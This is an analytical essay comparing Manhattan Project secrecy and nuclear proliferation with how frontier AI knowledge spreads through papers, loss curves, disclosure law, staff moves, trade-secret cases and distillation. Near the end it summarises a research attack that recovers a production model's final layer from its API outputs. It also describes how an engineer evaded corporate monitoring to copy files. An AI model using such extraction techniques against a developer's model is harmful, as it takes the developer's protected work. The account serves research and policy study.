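Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge handled highly enriched uranium dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, so a fairly small amount of uranium in a tank can start a self-sustaining chain reaction (criticality) and give people nearby a lethal dose of radiation. The chemist Harold Urey told a Senate committee in 1945 that Y-12's staff learned of this danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit before they began making the solutions.

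Quist isn't sure that the danger was real. J. M. Googin told him in 1988 that the staff had known about criticality and had designed their equipment accordingly. Googin said that the visitor recommended a larger safety margin, and that later measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe. But Richard Feynman, a Los Alamos physicist who went to inspect the plant, wrote in his memoirs that the staff did not know that water reduced the amount of uranium they could safely keep together. The accounts conflict over how much the staff knew, but in all of them the plant changed its practice on advice from Los Alamos that Groves's rule, strictly applied, would have blocked.

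Szilard went further, testifying in December 1945 that compartmentalization had stopped American scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. He said they should have known by the autumn of 1940, but the relevant facts were "in a different compartment". British scientists, who could talk to one another, worked it out and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without compartmentalization the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, before the invasion of Europe.

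Eighteen months seems too long, because by Szilard's own dates the Americans learned the answer less than a year late. But Quist also thinks secrecy probably caused a significant delay. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of the British report, and Breit, who organised the journal censorship, was secretive about his research on the neutrons that matter in a bomb. Both men were civilian scientists, and both delays came before Groves took over, so they are evidence against wartime scientific secrecy in general rather than Groves's version of it.

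The Navy had developed a way to enrich uranium by heating it as a liquid. Groves knew about its pilot plant by December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, at least two scientists broke the secrecy rules to tell Oppenheimer's staff about it. The staff then formally requested the information they already had, and Oppenheimer recommended the method through official channels. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant shortened the war by a week. That is a small part of the war, but it may have mattered to a project that put speed first. Szilard also said that colleagues regularly came to his office to tell him things he wasn't supposed to know. If that was common, the project worked as well as it did partly because people broke its secrecy rules.

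Other scientists found the rules hard to work under. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying working under the policy was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, who had worked on the project at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said the secrecy had wasted talent and "precious time".

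Groves maintained that compartmentalization sped up the work because it made people "stick to their knitting". In 1954 he explained that he had kept even his laboratory directors from seeing the whole project because so much of it was scientifically interesting that they would have drifted from one problem to another. He may have been right about some of them. But his rule worked only if someone knew in advance who needed which fact, and nobody did in the cases that Szilard and Urey described.

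Keeping the project secret from Congress was also politically useful. By the end of 1944, only seven members had received official briefings, and the rest approved the money without knowing its purpose. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, later said this secrecy was essential to avoid interference with such a project.

### The spies inside

Security officers caught Soviet informants at two laboratories. In early 1943 they found that Communist employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco through party members. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, a Soviet agent gathered considerable technical information before the FBI identified him in April 1944. One of his suspected contacts, an Army reserve officer, had taken highly classified papers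 with him to a posting in northern Canada, where officials confiscated them from his baggage.

These cases made officials overconfident. The official history claims that prompt action "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information", a belief that Aftergood (2014) calls mistaken. The officers did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, came to the United States with the British scientific mission. British officials vouched for him, and the Americans accepted their word. He worked in New York on separating uranium and then, from August 1944, in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. There he did calculations on implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates. He had begun passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while still in Britain. Shapin notes that Fuchs seems to have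 known little about how the project produced plutonium, but he gave away a great deal about the bomb's design.

Theodore Hall was eighteen when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in early 1944. He worked on experiments that measured implosion, and that autumn he contacted Soviet agents on his own initiative. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, worked in a shop that made moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. He passed on rough sketches of the moulds through a spy ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

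George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family and returned as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944. He monitored radiation there, which gave him access to much of the site. In 1945 he moved to Dayton, Ohio, where another plant produced polonium for the bomb's trigger. Most Americans first heard of him in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

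Compartments limited what some of these men could give away. Greenglass saw little beyond his workshop, and his sketches were crude. But people were still told what their jobs required, and Fuchs had to understand implosion to help design the bomb. Oppenheimer's exception let scientists at Los Alamos learn about more than their own tasks, but without it Fuchs would still have had the calculations he worked on. Koval's case shows a different weakness. His job was to check for radiation, so he had to go wherever it was, and making Oak Ridge safer required more radiation monitors to cross between compartments.

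Another failure was that Groves, according to Shapin, worried more about careless talk than about Soviet spies. Watching for careless talk would not expose a careful spy. In October 1944, the Soviet security chief, Merkulov, reported continuing efforts to get more detailed information on uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). With several sources, Moscow could compare facts from different compartments, which most of the project's own staff could not do. It is harder to say how much time this saved Soviet scientists.

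### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published a general account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. To decide what he could include, Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, had written a set of tests, which Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, reproduces:

| Test | Information passes if | or if |
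|---|---|---|
| I. Value | it is important for understanding the project as a whole | it is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
| II. Already within reach | competent scientists generally know it | they could deduce or guess it from what they know, given that the project succeeded |
| III. Little to protect | it has no real bearing on producing bombs | fifteen competent people, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year |

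Quist explains that an item had to meet at least one condition under each of the three headings. But the rules he prints join the second and third headings with "or", which would allow the release of anything valuable that met either of them. A fact that every physicist already knew but that helped in making bombs could be released only under this looser reading. The authors excluded the construction of the bomb in any case. James Conant, another adviser to Groves, approved the rules, and President Truman authorised the report's release.

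The second and third tests both allow for independent rediscovery. Smyth and Tolman asked how much work an outsider would need to do to uncover a secret, and they considered it hardly worth hiding anything a small team could find within a year. The second test also took into account that Hiroshima had shown a bomb was possible.

The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists soon had a Russian translation. Even physicists who had worked on the project learned from it what other compartments had been doing. One sentence in the first printing disclosed that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. Someone removed it from the Princeton University Press edition. The Russian translators said they had worked mainly from that edition, but their version includes the deleted sentence word for word.

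## How long did nuclear secrets last?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test in New Mexico. Since 1945, Americans had guessed that their monopoly would last anywhere from two years to forever. President Truman's announcement of the Soviet test that September surprised even people whose guesses had been close.

### The forecasts

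General Groves had access to more of the project's secrets than anyone else, but his forecasts of when the Soviets would build a bomb were among the worst. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told a House committee five to twenty years, and in November he told senators fifteen to twenty if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. Many of the scientists had met Soviet physicists before the war and expected a shorter wait. Szilard said six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing in 1946, said five, which meant about 1951. Oppenheimer, an exception, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this was a bad guess. Less than a year before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought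 mid-1953 the most likely date.

Groves had consulted the companies that built his plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, found that their executives had a very low opinion of Soviet industry. A DuPont official told Groves that Soviet mechanics at an ammonia plant had let the machinery "pound itself to death". In 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The drawings for Oak Ridge alone would have weighed more than 230 tons.

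Gordin thinks Groves was largely right that a shortage of uranium, ruined industry and the needs of a poor civilian population would slow the Soviets more than the physics would. But Groves did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would override those needs. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly by luck, because they had thought mainly about the physics, the one part of the work that Stalin could not speed up by terror. Secrecy also made the forecasts worse. Classification rules kept American agencies from pooling what they knew, and Groves, who knew the most about Soviet spying on the project, seems to have left it out of his estimates.

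### Spies and uranium

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) estimated that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee's staff had no Soviet records, so they reasoned from what four men could have revealed. One of them, Bruno Pontecorvo, may have passed on nothing before he defected in 1950, and the four did not include the spies Theodore Hall and George Koval. The staff added that the Soviets might well have broken the US nuclear monopoly without any spies. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet project after interviewing its surviving leaders, believes the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995).

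A more precise figure is hard to reach because Soviet scientists repeated much of the stolen work. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most of his staff where his information came from. He gained a reputation for brilliant intuition, and his teams had to work out the results for themselves.

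Some of the secrets mattered a great deal. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on, so they did not know how often its atoms split spontaneously, which affects how a bomb must work. They learned the rate from Fuchs, who also gave them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

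The Soviets still had to find the uranium to make plutonium. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), the Soviet secret police counted only 430 tons of available ore in the spring of 1945, and the shortage stalled the programme in the first years after the war. Groves was partly responsible for the shortage. In a December 1945 letter, he reported that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium (Groves, 1945).

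Soviet investigators searching Germany that year had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Kurchatov thought the find saved a year in building his first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in their occupation zone, and by 1951 about half of the project's 600,000 workers were mining uranium or looking for it.

Kurchatov originally promised a bomb for 1947. Problems at the first plutonium reactor closed it for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The 1949 test astonished the Americans, but it came two years after the promised date. The stolen design had reached Moscow in 1945, and the plutonium to test it was not ready until 1949. This is good evidence that a shortage of material delayed the Soviets more than a lack of information did, though without Fuchs they might have had the plutonium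 first and waited for the design.

### Five countries and two kinds of bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, which releases much more energy. The table gives each country's first fission test and its first hydrogen-bomb test above one megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT.

| Country | First fission test | First hydrogen bomb above one megaton | Outside help |
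|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | Spies in the wartime projects, German uranium and specialists |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | A few scientists from the wartime project in Canada |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | Soviet training and equipment until about 1960 |

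These dates are a poor measure of how long a secret held, because France and China began serious weapons work years after 1945. The length of each programme is a better measure. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years, although all the others knew from the start that it could be done. The time from a country's first fission test to its first megaton weapon shows no steady pattern either. China took less than three years, the United States more than seven, and France more than eight.

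### Rediscovering the hydrogen bomb

Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect". The Federation of American Scientists quotes the remark in a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. The secret was the design that Teller and Ulam worked out in 1951. Fuchs could not have revealed it, because he left Los Alamos in 1946 and was in a British prison by 1950.

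He did give the Soviets an account of an earlier American concept in 1948. Soviet leaders responded by setting up two groups and showing the stolen material to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, in the group that had not seen it, proposed a bomb with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel. The Soviets tested it in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. Unlike the American design, it could not be scaled up indefinitely.

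The Americans had tested their new design in November 1952, with a yield of ten megatons. Soviet officials were not sure that the explosion had been thermonuclear and did not know its yield. They learned more from the American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1954, because by then they had aircraft collecting radioactive debris. The debris confirmed that the Americans had a thermonuclear weapon, but Holloway says Soviet scientists did not work out the design from it. Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich then arrived at their own version of the Teller-Ulam idea, which the Soviets tested in November 1955.

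Holloway's best evidence that they did this without stolen plans is a letter the project's leaders sent to Khrushchev shortly before the test. They wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought it likely from the size of the American explosions. They would have had no reason to guess if they had stolen the principle. Holloway adds that the discovery was not totally independent, because the two countries were competing and each watched what the other achieved.

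The idea therefore stayed secret from Soviet physicists for about three years. The American public did not learn it until the *Progressive* affair of 1979, 28 years after Teller and Ulam came up with it.

Scientists had independently reached the same result once before. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a paper on how to calculate the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used the method in a secret memorandum to show that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Zeldovich and Khariton read Peierls's paper in Leningrad and reached much the same conclusion in 1941, before any spy had told them.

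### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country built one next. In May 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, started an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists with no access to secrets could design a bomb. It recruited David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, to work half-time. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965. None of them knew much about the subject. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion. Selden's interviewer did not seem to mind how little nuclear physics he knew.

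The three physicists could read anything unclassified and ask for computing help. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the laboratory kept its own knowledge from reaching them. They could put technical questions to a committee of senior staff only in writing, because they might have learned something from a raised eyebrow. The committee also acted as a support team and reported the results of imaginary experiments. The physicists recorded every possible leak, including an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk that they did not dare ask about. They also needed security clearances, because their own ideas would be born secret.

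They could have finished sooner with a gun-type bomb like the one used on Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium at another, but they chose plutonium implosion partly because it was a more interesting problem. They had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtained the declassified records, says the report was detailed enough for a machine shop to have built the device. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. Frank eventually told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of roughly the same order as Hiroshima.

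The result shows that secrecy could no longer keep a fission design from good physicists, but it shows much less about whether a country could build one. Under the rules, the three assumed that they could make any material in any shape, so they did not have to solve problems of procurement and manufacture, such as producing plutonium. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the final design thought that confidence in its expected yield was unwarranted, and nobody ever built it. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

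The designers noted that they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, though they said further study might change their minds. In December 1966 they predicted that China might test a hydrogen bomb within about a year, and it did so six months later.

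### What designers cannot write down

Frank used the briefings on the experiment to criticise the old belief that a few sheets of paper could give another country the secret of the bomb. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, developed this into a theory. Drawing on designers' recollections and the history of how nuclear weapons spread, they argue that designing a weapon depends on judgement that people acquire by working with experienced designers and that documents cannot replace. They conclude that if all design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, the world would in a limited sense have "uninvented" the bomb, and anyone who wanted it back would have to reinvent much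 of it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since included the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to undo.

The Soviet case fits the theory reasonably well. Kurchatov had a description of a working bomb and some excellent physicists, but he still took about as long after Hiroshima as the Americans had taken from the start of their programme. However, the shortage of uranium also explains much of that delay. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what else a new nuclear state needs, including fissile material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. It is hard to distinguish a programme delayed by one of these needs from one delayed by lack of skill.

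The best objection is that the Manhattan Project's staff also had no experienced bomb designers to learn from, yet acquired the skill in a few years. A lack of tacit knowledge can therefore delay a well-funded newcomer, but probably not for much longer than the first team took to learn. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that able people can teach themselves much of the judgement needed for design. It provides almost no evidence about manufacturing skill, because its rules took that skill as given.

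### Controlling materials or ideas

Many historians and arms-control scholars conclude that controlling fissile material has done more to slow the spread of the bomb than controlling information. The National Security Archive calls access to such material the most significant barrier to proliferation. The cost estimates in Frank's report support this conclusion. A typical plutonium production plant would have cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, whereas the design had taken three physicists a few years of mostly part-time work.

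It is also much easier to find a reactor or an enrichment plant than to track what physicists know. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons have not diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian use. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Holloway considers the treaty system fairly successful, although some countries that could have built a bomb also had less reason to want one because allies protected them. A state AI project could try to control computing power in a similar way.

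Controlling materials has limits too. Groves's hold on uranium lasted only until the Soviets searched harder, because the metal turned out to be fairly common. In his 1945 letter, Groves himself mentioned large low-grade deposits in Sweden.

Keeping weapon designs secret probably caused some delay as well. DeVolpi and colleagues, who opposed the government in the *Progressive* case, still accepted that secrecy can slow the spread of dangerous technology. If Fuchs had kept quiet, the Soviets would have had to discover plutonium's awkward behaviour for themselves, as Los Alamos had done. The published literature that helped the three at Livermore would have helped a real country too. Secrecy may matter most against a group that steals or buys fissile material, because it has already got past the main barrier but still needs a design. Selden thought terrorists could manage this if they had enough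 technical skill and a lot of resources.

### How the secret area shrank

The scientists who wrote the first declassification rules did not expect secrecy to work for long. In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman to lead a committee on what to release. According to Quist, its members, including Oppenheimer, reported that tight control made sense if the country expected war within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" over about twenty. The following August, four senior reviewers told Groves that nobody could keep "the facts of nature" classified for long, and that trying even for a year or two was bad for the country.

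Officials had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, and in 1947 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,200 they examined. The government later declassified some weapons data so that prosecutors could use it in open court at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1951, and more for another case in 1964, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*. The Federation of American Scientists' reviewer considered the changes under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, between 1993 and 1997, the largest since the Smyth Report. She released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium stocks, and most of the classified research on laser fusion.

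Details of weapon design remain secret, and officials sometimes protect them by withholding information that was never secret. When the Energy Department released the Nth Country reports, its reviewers blacked out the list of published books and articles that the three physicists had read.

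## How does AI knowledge spread from the company that produced it?

In June 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, a design for neural networks. A year later OpenAI used it in its first GPT model, and nearly every frontier model since has used a version of it. By the end of 2023 all eight researchers had left Google, and several had founded AI companies. The design therefore spread both through a paper anyone could read and through the people who understood it best. Rivals can also learn from a product they pay to use, and some people have taken company files.

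### Papers and code

Machine-learning researchers usually post a paper online before peer review, then submit it to a conference. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of them. A paper explains an algorithmic insight well enough for a competent team to try it, but tends to leave out the failed experiments and the many small settings that made the final one work. Released code supplies some of what is missing. In December 2024 DeepSeek explained how it had trained its V3 model using less precise arithmetic, which saves computing power. Two months later it released some of the software it used to run its chips, which engineers elsewhere could use without having to work out all its techniques themselves.

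OpenAI made the first well-known exception in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote fairly coherent text, and feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, then released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had withheld the weights but published the method, which probably keeps this sort of secret for the shortest time.

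When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method too. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave test scores and a long discussion of safety but no information about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

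Google also restricted what its researchers could publish. According to The Washington Post, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in February 2023 that they could publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had added layers of approval. One said they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now.

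In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues at Stanford and other universities scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and added several secretive companies since 2024, so the fall overstates how much any one company changed. The companies disclosed least about training data and computing power, which are among the things a rival would most like to know.

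The leading American companies stopped publishing their best methods for commercial reasons, without a government order, so a state project that banned publication would add less secrecy than it would have in 2017. As of late 2026, these companies still publish safety tests for new models, research on how models work internally, and selected measurements of their own progress. Universities and Chinese developers still publish detailed training methods, and a ban that covered only the American companies would leave that work public.

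### What a loss curve gives away

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that companies normally keep to themselves. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts the next fragment of a text after its main training run, or pretraining. It depends on the probability p that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual fragment, given the text before it)

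N is the number of fragments in the test. If a model gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt loss as a common measure for safety standards. He conceded that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

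Outsiders analysed the data at once. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concluded that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining. A competitor could infer from the same data where OpenAI's gains had come from and when their source changed.

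A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), thought most of this was already public. In *gw's Shortform*, gw recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. People in the field also widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in the two years before. gw suggested that OpenAI solved its problems, applied the accumulated research and then trained several larger models in quick succession, which would produce such a bend in the curve. gw offered this as the default explanation, without claiming to know it was true. If it is right, an attentive rival already knew most of the story and could use the numbers to confirm it.

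Confirmation that an advance is possible is still useful to competitors, even without the method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining was not running out of gains, as many people had come to think. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a larger training run now knows that pretraining can still improve, although it has not learned how OpenAI did it. The Nth Country physicists had a similar advantage, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

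The curve also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which software rewards models for solving problems, because loss does not measure it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments.

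Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that labs rarely share such data and that Anthropic was "responding in kind". In 1939 the French physicists published partly because they expected someone else to. Pachocki's proposal depends instead on cooperation, with each developer promising the others not to pass a certain level of loss until it can monitor its models well enough. A state project that classified its loss figures could not easily take part.

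### What the law makes companies disclose

California now requires AI developers to disclose some information. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may black out trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A separate state law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data.

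The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure, but much of it is not public. Since August 2025, developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe have had to publish a summary of their training material. They must also keep technical documents that cover the model's architecture, its number of weights and the computing power used in training, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials there must keep the documents confidential, so rivals cannot read them, but the information is then also held outside the United States.

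These laws cover risks and data, so a developer can comply with all of them without publishing its algorithmic insights or its training method.

### People who change jobs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do much of their AI research in California, which has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete agreements, contracts in which an employee promises not to join a rival after leaving. Since 2024 the state has also refused to enforce such contracts signed elsewhere. Employees may take their general skill and experience to a new job, but not trade secrets. California courts will not block a move merely because the employee would find it hard to avoid using what they know in the new job.

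The *State of Talent Report* (2025), by the venture capital firm SignalFire, found that Anthropic still employed 80 per cent of its recruits two years after hiring them, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Turnover was far higher among the builders at Hanford, but hardly any of them knew what the plant was for. The people moving between AI companies, by contrast, include those who designed the latest models.

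Groups of researchers sometimes leave a company together. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had led research there while OpenAI built GPT-3. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired more than a dozen OpenAI researchers for a new laboratory, reportedly with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Researchers who move take ideas with them, and some of the skill needed to use them. They also know which expensive experiments failed, and this unpublished knowledge can save the new employer months. It is hard to say how much any company has gained this way, because there are counts of the researchers who moved but no measure of what they remember.

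Other places allow employers to slow this down. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has used non-competes in Britain that keep some staff away from rivals for six months to a year on full pay. The field moves so fast that much of what someone knows is probably out of date after a year away.

Many of these researchers also come from abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, used first degrees as a rough guide to where the researchers who wrote the best papers at NeurIPS in 2022 came from. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degrees in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Most of the Chinese researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace later traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found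 that 87 were still at one in 2025.

Chinese companies also depend less on returning researchers than one might guess. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. An exit ban on American staff would not have affected the first group, who learned the field in China from openly published research.

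Chinese officials seem to worry about AI experts leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and no published rule sets out who may travel.

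### Trade secrets in court

American prosecutors have won one major case about AI trade secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding evaded Google's monitoring by pasting the text into a notes application on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software Google uses to run large AI training jobs. Meanwhile, Ding was working with one Chinese start-up and founding another. During Ding's trips to China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was at work there.

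Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not really secrets because thousands of employees could open them, but in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Google had taken months to discover the theft, and the investigation began in earnest only after the company learned that Ding had presented the start-up to investors in Beijing.

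Lawsuits between companies have been less successful. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for allegedly copying files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired several xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed that complaint because it described what the former employees did but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

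Both sets of cases depended on copied files, because copying leaves a record. If Li had memorised an idea and explained it to new colleagues, xAI would have had almost no evidence. That is also illegal if the idea is a trade secret, but the employer has to find out about it first.

### What rivals learn from a product

Anyone who uses a model can test what it does well, and its speed and price hint at its size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a model's outputs can also reveal some of its weights. A model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, perhaps a few thousand long, into a score for each of the many thousands of text fragments it might write next. These scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the list. By collecting enough outputs and counting those ways, the researchers worked out the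 length of the list in two small OpenAI models. For less than $20, they also recovered the models' last layers, up to a mathematical transformation, but not the rest of the weights. OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack.

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's abilities without copying its weights. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a developer records the probability a strong model gives to each possible answer, then trains a weaker model to match those probabilities. Outsiders normally see only the text the strong model writes, so they send it many questions, discard the bad answers and train their own model to write the good ones. If the strong model shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the steps as well.

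How well one model can learn from another's outputs depends a lot on the model being trained. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but little of its factual accuracy. DeepSeek had a better result in January 2025, when it trained a smaller Alibaba model on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written out by its own R1 model. The smaller model solved about 73 per cent of the problems on a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, which outsiders usually can't do with American models.

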